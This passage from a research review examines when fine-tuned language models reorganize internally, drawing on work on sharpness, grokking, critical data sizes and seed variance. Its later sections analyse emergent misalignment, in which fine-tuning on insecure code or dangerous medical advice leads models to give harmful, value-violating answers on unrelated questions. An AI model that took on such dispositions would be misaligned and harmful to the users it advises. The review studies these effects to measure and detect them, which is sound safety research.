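where *d* is the number of dimensions and σₙ is the strength of the feature. Once the features are weaker than 2*ds*², learning another one does more harm than good, because it gives the noise something else to disturb. Larger disturbances bring this point forward. In the experiments, higher fine-tuning rates did too.

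Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate can offset the greater sensitivity, but the model sometimes learns the new task less well as a result. In one set of tests, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each model and still found that longer pretraining eventually hurt results on some tasks.

Rofin and colleagues argue that learning rate decay during pretraining is more responsible than the number of tokens. A lower rate raises the limit 2/η, so the model can settle in sharper regions. They estimated sharpness by making tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions shifted. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting and feature rotation after fine-tuning increased at the same stage.

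This explanation is plausible but unproven. The small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained all ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more sensitive. That doesn't settle the question, since a longer run also spends more steps at low rates. Rofin and colleagues tried to test the cause directly by continuing to pretrain SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, with and without learning rate decay. Sharpness followed a similar curve in both runs. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the runs were too short or that a change of dataset affected the result.

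If sharpness is the cause, correcting for both sharpness and learning rate may work better than correcting for learning rate alone. In the step-by-step measurements, fine-tuning a sharper checkpoint had the same kind of effect as raising the learning rate. This fits the two-weight model, where the product of learning rate and sharpness, η*S*, determines whether training can settle. A developer could estimate sharpness before fine-tuning and use the product to compare models. Rofin and colleagues didn't test whether the product predicts when features or circuits start to change.

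### The starting circuit changes how long adaptation takes

Even two models with the same task, architecture and algorithm can adapt at different speeds because their circuits differ in size. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31, where sums wrap around to 0 after 30. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Ordinary training produced a concentrated circuit, equivalent to about 154 equally important neurons in the first layer. When the researchers rescaled the error signals so that every neuron in that layer received one of the same size, the circuit spread over the equivalent of about 254 neurons. Both networks used the same algorithm and were at least 97% accurate.

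The learning rate had little effect on the size of the circuit in these networks, which the researchers trained from scratch. Across three rates spanning a factor of ten, and two strengths of weight decay, the circuits used the equivalent of 53% to 63% of the layer. Changing the training rule by rescaling the error signals had a far larger effect, raising this to 99%.

Sager and colleagues then fine-tuned the addition networks on subtraction and counted the epochs each network needed to get 90% of new problems right. Each epoch was one step, because every step used all the training examples. The concentrated network took 640 epochs on average and the distributed one took 1,540, with no overlap between their ranges across ten seeds. A network with no pretraining took 1,410, so pretraining on addition saved no time when the circuit was distributed.

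The researchers produced each kind of circuit in two ways to check that the circuit, rather than the training rule, caused the difference. The two concentrated networks took 616 and 536 epochs to adapt to subtraction, and the two distributed ones took 1,572 and 1,408. Much of the advantage came from about 85 neurons that the concentrated circuit hardly used, which left them free to learn subtraction. Removing them left accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the adaptation time from 652 to 1,204 epochs.

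The advantage depended on the new task. The two networks took 1,800 and 1,940 epochs to learn multiplication, while a new network took 1,200. They took 204 and 224 epochs to learn to add two numbers and then add 7, which needs only a different readout. A threshold would therefore have to account for the starting circuit and how much of it the new task can reuse.

The researchers also repeated the switch from addition to subtraction at a lower and a higher fine-tuning rate.

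| Learning rate | Concentrated circuit | Distributed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1,933 epochs | 3,733 epochs |
| 0.001 | 640 epochs | 1,540 epochs |
| 0.003 | 267 epochs | 667 epochs |

The concentrated circuit adapted about twice as fast as the other at every learning rate. If the rate affected only speed, raising it tenfold should cut adaptation time tenfold, from 1,933 to 193 epochs for the concentrated circuit and from 3,733 to 373 for the other. The first prediction is reasonably close to the measured 267, given that the researchers checked accuracy only every 100 epochs, but the second is too low by almost half. Dividing by ten therefore roughly worked for only one of the two starting circuits. These times measure behaviour, so they don't show when the circuits changed.

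## Is there a number of training examples that triggers reorganization?

No study has found a number of training examples that reliably triggers reorganization in a language model. Small networks trained on arithmetic seem to have a data threshold below which memorization replaces a general solution, but this threshold depends on the network's state when training starts. In language models, the best-known transition linked to dataset size is a bend in the test loss, which occurs at very different dataset sizes in different models and tasks.

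### More examples usually mean more steps

In one pass at a batch size of 16, 1,600 examples give 100 steps and 400 give 25. A study that changes only the dataset size therefore also changes the number of steps, and often the learning-rate schedule, because a rate that falls until the end of training falls more slowly in a longer run. If a circuit reorganized with 1,600 examples but not with 400, the extra examples might have mattered only because they added 75 steps. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for programming, reports a related problem. It could not fully separate the number of epochs from another setting, because the number of updates grew with the training set.

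Making more passes over a smaller dataset can keep the number of training steps fixed, but the model then sees each example more often. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on worked solutions to reasoning problems. For the same number of steps, the models scored higher on mathematics and science tests after many passes over few examples than after few passes over many, so the number of steps alone did not predict the scores.

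Repetition had the opposite effect in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In five of six combinations of model and task, the loss was lowest with 15,000 examples and two epochs. At the same batch size, that takes 50% more steps than four epochs on 5,000 examples, so extra steps can't explain why the loss was higher with more repetition. Both studies measured behaviour, but they suggest that a threshold expressed as a number of examples would have to specify whether the examples are new or repeated.

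The most direct evidence about circuits comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five datasets of 500 to 100,000 artificial examples. As mentioned earlier, they found that dataset size had no clear effect on how much the circuits changed. This counts against a threshold anywhere in that 200-fold range, but all five runs could have passed a threshold below 500 examples. If every run had the same number of epochs, the result would also count against a threshold in the corresponding range of training steps.

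### Why memorization should lose to a general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) makes the best theoretical case for a real data threshold. They studied grokking, the delayed switch to a general solution that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. Their main task was addition modulo 113, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems.

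A network can learn this task by memorizing the answer to each training problem or by building a circuit that works for every problem. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already described the general circuit in a very similar network. That circuit represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads the sum from the result.

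Both solutions can get every training problem right, so accuracy on those problems can't decide between them. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay does. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × *P*²

Here *P* is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

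The general circuit needs no extra weight for a new example, because it already gives the right answer. The memorizing circuit has to store that example, so its weights must grow with the dataset. The critical dataset size, *D*(crit), is the point at which the two are equally efficient:

*P*(memorizing, *D*(crit)) = *P*(general)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a *P*² of 30 to reach a certain confidence, while memorization needs 0.02 per example. The critical size is then 1,500 examples. Memorization is favored with 1,000 examples, where it needs a *P*² of 20, but the general circuit is favored with 3,000, where memorization needs 60. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays at 1,500. This last step assumes that the crossover is the same at every level of confidence, since α also affects how confident the network becomes.

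To test the main assumption, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorize. Networks trained on larger datasets needed larger weights to reach the same confidence. In networks that used only the general circuit, the weight size needed did not depend on the amount of data. Both results varied considerably between seeds.

### Losing a general solution by training on less data

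The theory predicts that a network can lose its general circuit if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained a network on all 12,769 problems until it learned the general solution, then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining problems fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect.

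This experiment resembles fine-tuning because it continues training on a smaller dataset. Every step used the whole subset, so the effect of fewer examples is not confused with the effect of fewer steps. Nothing in the subset contradicted what the network had already learned.

The researchers repeated the experiment at several strengths of weight decay. The curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided, with accuracy falling sharply at the same point. Most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried gave the same result. In these networks, the critical size therefore transferred between strengths of weight decay without correction.

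The shift between circuits was more gradual than the fall in accuracy suggests. Varma and colleagues estimated the strength of the general circuit from the part of the output that followed its mathematical pattern, and attributed the rest to memorization. As the subset grew, the ratio of the general circuit's strength to the memorizing circuit's rose smoothly, by a factor of more than a million overall. Accuracy changes sharply with this ratio when neither circuit clearly dominates. The estimate tends to count some of the memorizing circuit's output as the general circuit's.

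### The critical size depends on the starting network

The critical dataset size depended on the network's starting weights, even for the same task and architecture. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% accuracy on new problems, while networks that already had the general circuit kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

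This matters for fine-tuning, which always begins with existing circuits. A threshold measured by training from scratch would have been at least twice the amount of data this network needed to keep its general solution. The critical size also varied with the seed.

Near the critical size, the answer can depend on when the researchers stop training. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs before rising to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit. Anyone who stopped training during the plateau would have concluded that 1,532 examples were too few for full generalization.

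*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also found that networks needed a minimum amount of data to generalize on modular addition. Networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples stayed below 50% accuracy on new problems. Above the minimum, adding data reduced the time to generalize from 3,500 steps to 500, while the time to memorize hardly changed.

These results come from very small networks. Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers on tasks with two distinct kinds of solution and no solutions in between. They don't expect such a clean division in a language model with many overlapping circuits. They also ran the ungrokking experiments on other tasks for 100,000 steps, 400 times as many as in Wang and colleagues' 250-step fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning might end long before a language model replaced a circuit, even if the dataset were below a critical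 size.

### Weight decay still changes the timing

Weight decay strongly affects how long the change takes, even if it doesn't determine which circuit the model ends up using. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), roughly 90% to 100% of small transformers generalized when weight decay was between 0.1 and 2.0, but the time they needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 over that range. A step threshold measured at one end would be wrong by a factor of about 13 at the other.

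Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the time to generalize across 384 combinations of settings. These networks were simpler than transformers and did addition or division modulo a prime number. The fitted rule was

*T* ∝ *H*^(−0.27) × *D*^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where *T* is the number of steps, *H* the width of the network, *D* the share of all possible problems in the training data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalization about four times as fast. Every step used the full dataset, so this was not an effect of extra steps. Doubling the learning rate made it only 1.4 times as fast, so correcting for intrinsic time would not have given a constant threshold.

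Among runs that generalized, the rule explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of *T*. The rule is a power law, so it gives a finite time for any amount of data above zero and has no critical dataset size. Kataria's smallest datasets had about 2,800 and 3,800 examples, well above the critical sizes in Varma and colleagues' experiments. The rule would probably fail closer to the critical size, where Varma and colleagues describe the time as rising faster than exponentially as data shrinks.

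Kataria also found that nearly all networks generalized when weight decay (λ) was at least 1, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Some of the networks counted as failures may simply have needed more than the 150,000 steps they were given. According to the fitted rule, lowering λ from 3 to 0.1 makes generalization take almost nine times as long, so a network that needed 20,000 steps at 3 would need about 176,000 at 0.1.

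Other evidence is harder to explain by timing alone. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained tiny networks on 80% of the possible problems in addition modulo 10. The share that generalized was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and 0% with 1.0. The low shares at 0 and 0.01 could mean that training was too short, but a decay of 1.0 apparently prevented the networks from learning at all. Varma and colleagues' theory would not apply at 1.0, because it assumes that both circuits can fit the training data. It also needs weight decay or another force that favours efficient circuits.

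The size of the weights may predict when a model generalizes better than the number of training steps or examples does. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) varied the learning rate tenfold at a fixed weight decay. The time to generalize changed sevenfold, but the size of the weights at that moment stayed between 48.7 and 49.1, and it was also stable across different amounts of data. However, it rose from about 49 to 63 when weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, and it was larger for tasks with more numbers, so a threshold based on weight size would need to correct for both weight decay and the task.

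### A bend in the loss of fine-tuned language models

Language models have a different kind of data threshold, in the curve that relates their test loss to the number of fine-tuning examples. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to seven billion weights. They used three tasks and up to 15 dataset sizes, including no fine-tuning, with the largest at about 1.6 million examples. The loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply, and eventually followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. They describe this with a "rectified scaling law":

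*L*(*D*) = *B* / (*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*

*L* is the test loss after fine-tuning on *D* examples. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, *B* sets how far the initial loss lies above *E*, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added. *D*ₗ, the pre-learned data size, represents the amount of fine-tuning data that pretraining is equivalent to.

While *D*^β is much smaller than *D*ₗ, new examples make little difference. The two terms are equal at

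*D* = *D*ₗ^(1/β)

At the bend, the avoidable part of the loss has fallen to half its initial value. With β = 0.5, the bend occurs at 2,500 examples if the pre-learned size, *D*ₗ, is 50, and at 10,000 if it is 100. The formula compares *D*ₗ with *D*^β, so despite its name, *D*ₗ is not a number of examples.

The curve does not jump at the bend. With *D*ₗ = 50, β = 0.5, *B* = 100 and *E* = 1, the formula gives these losses:

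| Fine-tuning examples | Test loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.67 |
| 2,500 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 250,000 | 1.18 |

The location of the bend also depends on its definition. Lin and colleagues prove that, on logarithmic axes, the curve is steepest at

*D* = (*D*ₗ² + *BD*ₗ/*E*)^(1/(2β))

In this example, that is 7,500 examples, three times as many as the simpler formula gives.

The law fits the measurements well, with an average error of 0.007 in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 0.036 for a law without the pre-learned term. But the experiments did not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps. Each run lasted up to 20 epochs and ended early if the loss stopped improving. At a batch size of 64, 200 examples allowed at most about 80 steps, while a single pass over the largest dataset took 25,600. Some of the slow improvement with small datasets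 could therefore be due to short training, unless those runs had already stopped improving. The researchers also searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each model, so these settings could differ between the curves.

### The bend moves with the model and the task

According to Lin and colleagues, the bend comes later for harder tasks and earlier for stronger models. Almost all models had passed it once their test loss fell below 2.2. Their published losses show how many examples this took for GPT-2 (124 million weights), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion). Each count is the size of the smallest tested dataset that brought the loss below 2.2.

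| Model | Mixed instructions | English to Chinese | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 409,600 | 25,600 | 12,800 |
| GPT-2 XL | 204,800 | 12,800 | 200 |
| OPT-1.3B | 3,200 | 6,400 | 200 |

These figures show why a fixed number of examples would not transfer, although they are not fitted pre-learned sizes. On mixed instructions, GPT-2 XL needed 64 times as many examples as OPT-1.3B, even though the two models are about the same size. A correction for each task would not work either, because GPT-2 XL needed 16 times as many examples for instructions as for translation, while OPT-1.3B needed half as many for instructions as for translation.

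The fitted exponent β can vary too. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, applied the same law to the error rate on mathematics problems after training three Llama models on artificial examples. The model with one billion weights had a β of 0.34, lower than the value shared by the two larger models. Because β is an exponent, small differences in it can move the bend a long way. With *D*ₗ = 50, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.34 would move the bend from 2,500 to about 99,000. Qin and colleagues measured *D* in tokens rather than examples, so their constants can't be compared with Lin and colleagues' without conversion.

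A follow-up by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, replaces the fixed pre-learned size with a term that includes the learning rate η and the number of steps *t*:

*F* = ‖*e*^(−ηΘ*t*) (*f*₀ − *y*)‖²

Here *f*₀ − *y* is the model's initial error, and Θ describes how training on one example affects the output for another. The term includes the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which equals intrinsic time when the rate is constant. Across 14 models and three datasets, the new formula predicted test losses with errors of 0.017 to 0.036, compared with 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law.

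This improvement does not show that the correction for steps is right. Zeng and colleagues fitted *t* along with the other constants when they predicted losses, so it was not simply the measured length of a run. Oddly, more training also raises the formula's predicted loss if the other terms stay the same, because it shrinks *F*, which is in the denominator. A smaller initial error has the same effect, even though a good start should count as more pre-learned data.

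Each point on the curve is the final loss of a separate model trained on a different amount of data, so the bend does not mark a moment within a training run. Neither group measured circuits. The curve could bend because models use their existing circuits more effectively, and a model could also reorganize its circuits while its loss stayed on the same smooth curve.

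## Why do reported thresholds fail to replicate across seeds and model families?

Reported thresholds fail to replicate partly because chance affects when a model changes, and partly because studies that compare models also differ in learning rates, training data and tests. In the best-studied case from fine-tuning, two runs of one model that differed only in seed showed the same change after about step 12 and about step 24. Correcting for the learning rate or schedule can't remove such a gap, because both runs had the same settings.

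### Averages can hide two kinds of run

Researchers usually train one model per setting, or average over a few. To see what this misses, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size, identical except for the seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

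Suppose 40% of a model's runs score 90% and the rest score zero. The average is 36%, a score that no run has. If a slightly larger model succeeds in 60% of runs, the average rises only to 54%, but the most common result jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see that jump and call it a threshold, although the chance of success has risen by 20 percentage points.

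Similarly, as the addition models grew, their most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The one sudden change in the distribution itself was the first appearance of successful runs, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. This happened at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. A real minimum size can therefore be far from the size at which a single run happens to improve.

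The split into two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any part of the answer. Pass-or-fail scoring can make a steady change look sudden, but it did not cause this split.

Their experiment on a pretrained model is closer to fine-tuning. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or above. A study with one seed could therefore have put the threshold on either side of 10%.

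Randomizing the weights in two layers disturbs a model far more than changing the data order does, so this experiment probably overstates how much ordinary fine-tuning runs vary. The experiment also measured only whether an ability appeared by the end of training, not the step at which it appeared.

### Onsets vary between seeds, but their order is more stable

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints saved during pretraining to measure when Pythia models learned certain tasks. They tested ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat, and they defined onset as the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct. Onset varied widely between seeds of the same size. Larger models learned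 the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

To find out what had changed inside a model, the researchers compared the checkpoints just before and just after the onset. For each attention head, they copied the attention pattern (how much the head reads from each earlier position) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, then ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use these patterns, but its heads did not yet produce them.

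This is unusually direct evidence that a random onset can reflect a change in the components that do a task. Still, most of the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks abrupt could have taken hundreds of steps. The experiment also concerns pretraining, and fine-tuning may be less random when the new task can reuse attention patterns the model already has.

A controlled experiment supports the same explanation. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops as the model learned the outputs, and different seeds learned them in different orders. When they steered the model's attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Much of the variation in timing therefore seems to come from how long a model takes to find the relevant inputs.

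Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured when models trained from scratch learned each of eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. A task counted as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. Across three seeds, the onset of learning for the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps.

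A change of seed could shift the onset as much as moving from the smallest model to the largest. In the main runs, the largest model had about 370 times as many weights as the smallest and learned the medium versions of the hard tasks 3,000 to 3,500 steps sooner.

The order of events replicated better. With every seed, models learned the easy tasks early and the hard tasks late, and their internal activity collapsed to a few dimensions before they learned any hard task. The timing of the collapse is not very surprising, because it always came within roughly the first 1,000 steps and Billa classed tasks as hard when models learned them later. The depth of the collapse did not predict which hard task a model would learn first.

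One of Billa's causal experiments gave opposite results with two different seeds. Freezing the first layer of the smallest model for 1,000 steps made it learn three-digit addition 8,000 steps sooner with one seed, but later than normal with another. From the first run alone, one might have concluded that early changes in that layer delay learning addition.

### Emergent misalignment in 12 open models

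Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a reported onset during fine-tuning replicates, because many groups have studied it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most of the evidence is about models' behaviour rather than their circuits.

The largest study of its timing is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion weights. Each model trained with LoRA for one epoch on 5,400 code examples, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples. They planned two seeds per model, but one model has results for only one seed. They paired each run on insecure code with a control run on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

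The researchers tested every model on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well they fitted human values. A run counted as misaligned if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than its control.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both seeds. Three models were misaligned with one seed, and the other seven with neither. For the five affected models, the table gives the last safe step, which is the latest checkpoint at which the difference from the control was not significant. It also includes results from a second experiment on bad medical advice.

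| Model | Insecure code, first seed | Insecure code, second seed | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | not misaligned | 28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | not misaligned | 36 | no safe step |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | not misaligned | 32 | 1 |

On insecure code, the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across models in a run of 43 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, so this range could reflect differences in susceptibility, in how far each step moved the weights, or both. It is therefore weaker evidence against a fixed number of steps than it appears.

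In the two seeds of Qwen3-235B, the last safe step came after about 1,500 and 3,100 examples, when the model had learned 75% and 97% of the coding task, respectively. The last safe steps therefore differ between seeds whether they are measured in examples or in progress on the task.

But some of that gap may be noise in the test. The researchers searched backwards from the end of the run, so one checkpoint that narrowly missed significance could move the last safe step from 12 to 24. The last safe step also depends on how many completions are tested. With four times as many, a difference about half as large would be significant, so the last safe step would tend to come earlier even for the same models.

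Whether a model counts as misaligned is just as sensitive to small differences. Llama-3.1-70B counts as unaffected on its first seed because its *p*-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off. Its score on that seed was 0.99 points below the control, almost the same as the 1.02-point gap that counts as misalignment in Qwen3-235B.

Two seeds also give little evidence of how often a model becomes misaligned. If 30% of a model's runs became misaligned, a pair of runs would both be misaligned 9% of the time, and neither would be 49% of the time. Some of the seven apparently resistant models could have become misaligned with other seeds.

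### The onset depends on the behaviour tested

Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the second run of Qwen3-235B, the last safe step was 12 on the unfinished sentences and 36 on TruthfulQA. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it was 36 on the unfinished sentences and 3 on TruthfulQA.

The paper suggests that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task degrade first, and it treats truthfulness as closer to insecure code than general alignment is. Its timings don't clearly support this. In the five runs where both measures declined, truthfulness declined later than alignment in three, at the same point in one and earlier in one.

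Even within a single kind of test, results depend on the choice of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked to showcase the effect gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. Studies that use different questions could therefore report different onsets even if they tested the same checkpoints.

### A lower learning rate and different data

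Schreiber and Goldstein could not examine checkpoints of GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so they repeated the training at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the alignment gap between it and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

If the two runs had the same number of steps and the same schedule shape, the slower run had only 3% of the default run's intrinsic time. It still learned nearly the whole task, so the default run must have continued far beyond what the task required. This fits the claim that misalignment comes from overtraining. But a single run at one lower learning rate can't rule out that the lower rate only delayed the misalignment.

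The medical experiment shows how much the data matters. All 12 models became misaligned, including the seven that had shown no effect after training on insecure code. For eleven of them, the last safe step was between 1 and 4, and the other had no safe step. On average, the training loss had fallen only 39% of the way by then, whereas in the coding runs the models had learned 93% of the task.

This early onset may not be emergent misalignment in the strict sense. The test includes questions about human safety, so a model trained to give dangerous medical advice would do badly on some of them without generalizing very far. Truthfulness is less closely related to the training data, and it declined in only seven of the 12 models, usually much later. Its onset could also vary widely with the data used. In GPT-OSS-120B, the last safe step for truthfulness was 40 in the affected coding run and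 4 in the medical run.

### A rotation in the weights that did not predict behaviour

A threshold in behaviour would be more convincing if something inside the model changed at the same time. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce such an internal change in *An Emergent Mirage*. They say a 2025 study by Edward Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, using the smallest possible LoRA adapter (the set of weights LoRA adds to a model).

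Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect a turn in the path of the adapter's weights, they compared the weights at step *t* with those five steps before and after:

turn(*t*) = cos(*v*(*t*−5) − *v*(*t*), *v*(*t*+5) − *v*(*t*))

Here *v* is the adapter's weights, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The result is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and +1 if they reverse direction.

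The measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but Rao and colleagues found no corresponding change in the rate of misaligned answers. The later phases had no such spike. Instead, the path turned back and forth repeatedly, whether the training data was safe or risky. A developer using the turn as a warning sign would have had a false alarm near step 200 and no clear signal later.

The evidence is limited because, according to the paper, the spike comes from runs with a single adapter, while the misalignment scores compared with it come from runs with adapters throughout the model. The experiment also covers only one base model, so it shows that the earlier pattern isn't universal but doesn't show how often it occurs.

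Rao and colleagues' second finding concerns the return to safe behaviour, where an apparent threshold of 40 examples was mostly a consequence of answer length. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

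### Model size explains less than it first appears to

Schreiber and Goldstein propose that larger models are more susceptible to misalignment. Across their 12 open models and GPT-4o, whose size they had to estimate, model size correlated with the drop in alignment at 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Consistent misalignment from code appeared only above 200 billion weights.

The paper acknowledges that the two models with the largest effects, or differences between model families, could account for the correlation on code. Model size may also be confounded with learning rate. If the rules for choosing the rate depended on model size, the larger models differed in training as well as in size.

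Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, removed that difference by fine-tuning eight models with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.00001. They used 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a model whose rate of bad answers rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5. The table gives the average over behaviours and datasets.

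| Model | Weights (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |

The shift has no clear relation to model size. The two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount, although one is three times as large as the other, and Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B. These results show that size is a poor guide below 200 billion weights, a range that includes most models developers fine-tune themselves. They don't refute a threshold above 200 billion, because none of these models comes close to that size.

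The choice of dataset probably explains some of the disagreement. Llama-3.3-70B was the second most susceptible model here, but Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment in it after training on insecure code, while in their medical experiment it had a last safe step of 4. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code had little effect on answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues showcased, and the average misalignment rate across their models was zero.

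The same settings can train some models more than others. Most attention layers in Qwen3.8-27B are of an unusual kind that the adapters did not modify, which may be why the model barely changed. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect damage rather than misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed. The researchers tested only the final models, so their results show how far behaviour shifted but not when.

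### Training loss is a better clock than steps

If learning rates and schedules cause much of the disagreement, runs should agree more closely when compared at equal training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the training loss.

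They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would show that the schedule could affect misalignment other than by slowing learning.

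With 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage of one schedule over another was about 16 points out of 100 for harmlessness. With 320 questions, it fell to about 2 points, so most of the apparent difference between schedules came from the test's small size. On the 320 questions, training loss had correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 with the two alignment scores and accounted for more than half of the variation in each. On 200 everyday questions, the correlation was only 0.51, so the loss accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

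This supports using training loss to measure training progress within one model and dataset, but the experiment covered a narrow range of learning rates. Its example runs used 0.00001 and 0.00003. Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same training loss and found that higher learning rates changed internal features more. If the schedules had differed more in learning rate, models with the same loss might therefore have shown different levels of misalignment.

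Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between progress on the coding task and alignment (0.07 on average), which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. This may be because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by how often the model wrote insecure code. That score can reach its maximum while the loss is still falling, because the model keeps becoming more confident. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned the task by step 8, so its task score was the same at that step as at any later step where misalignment grew.

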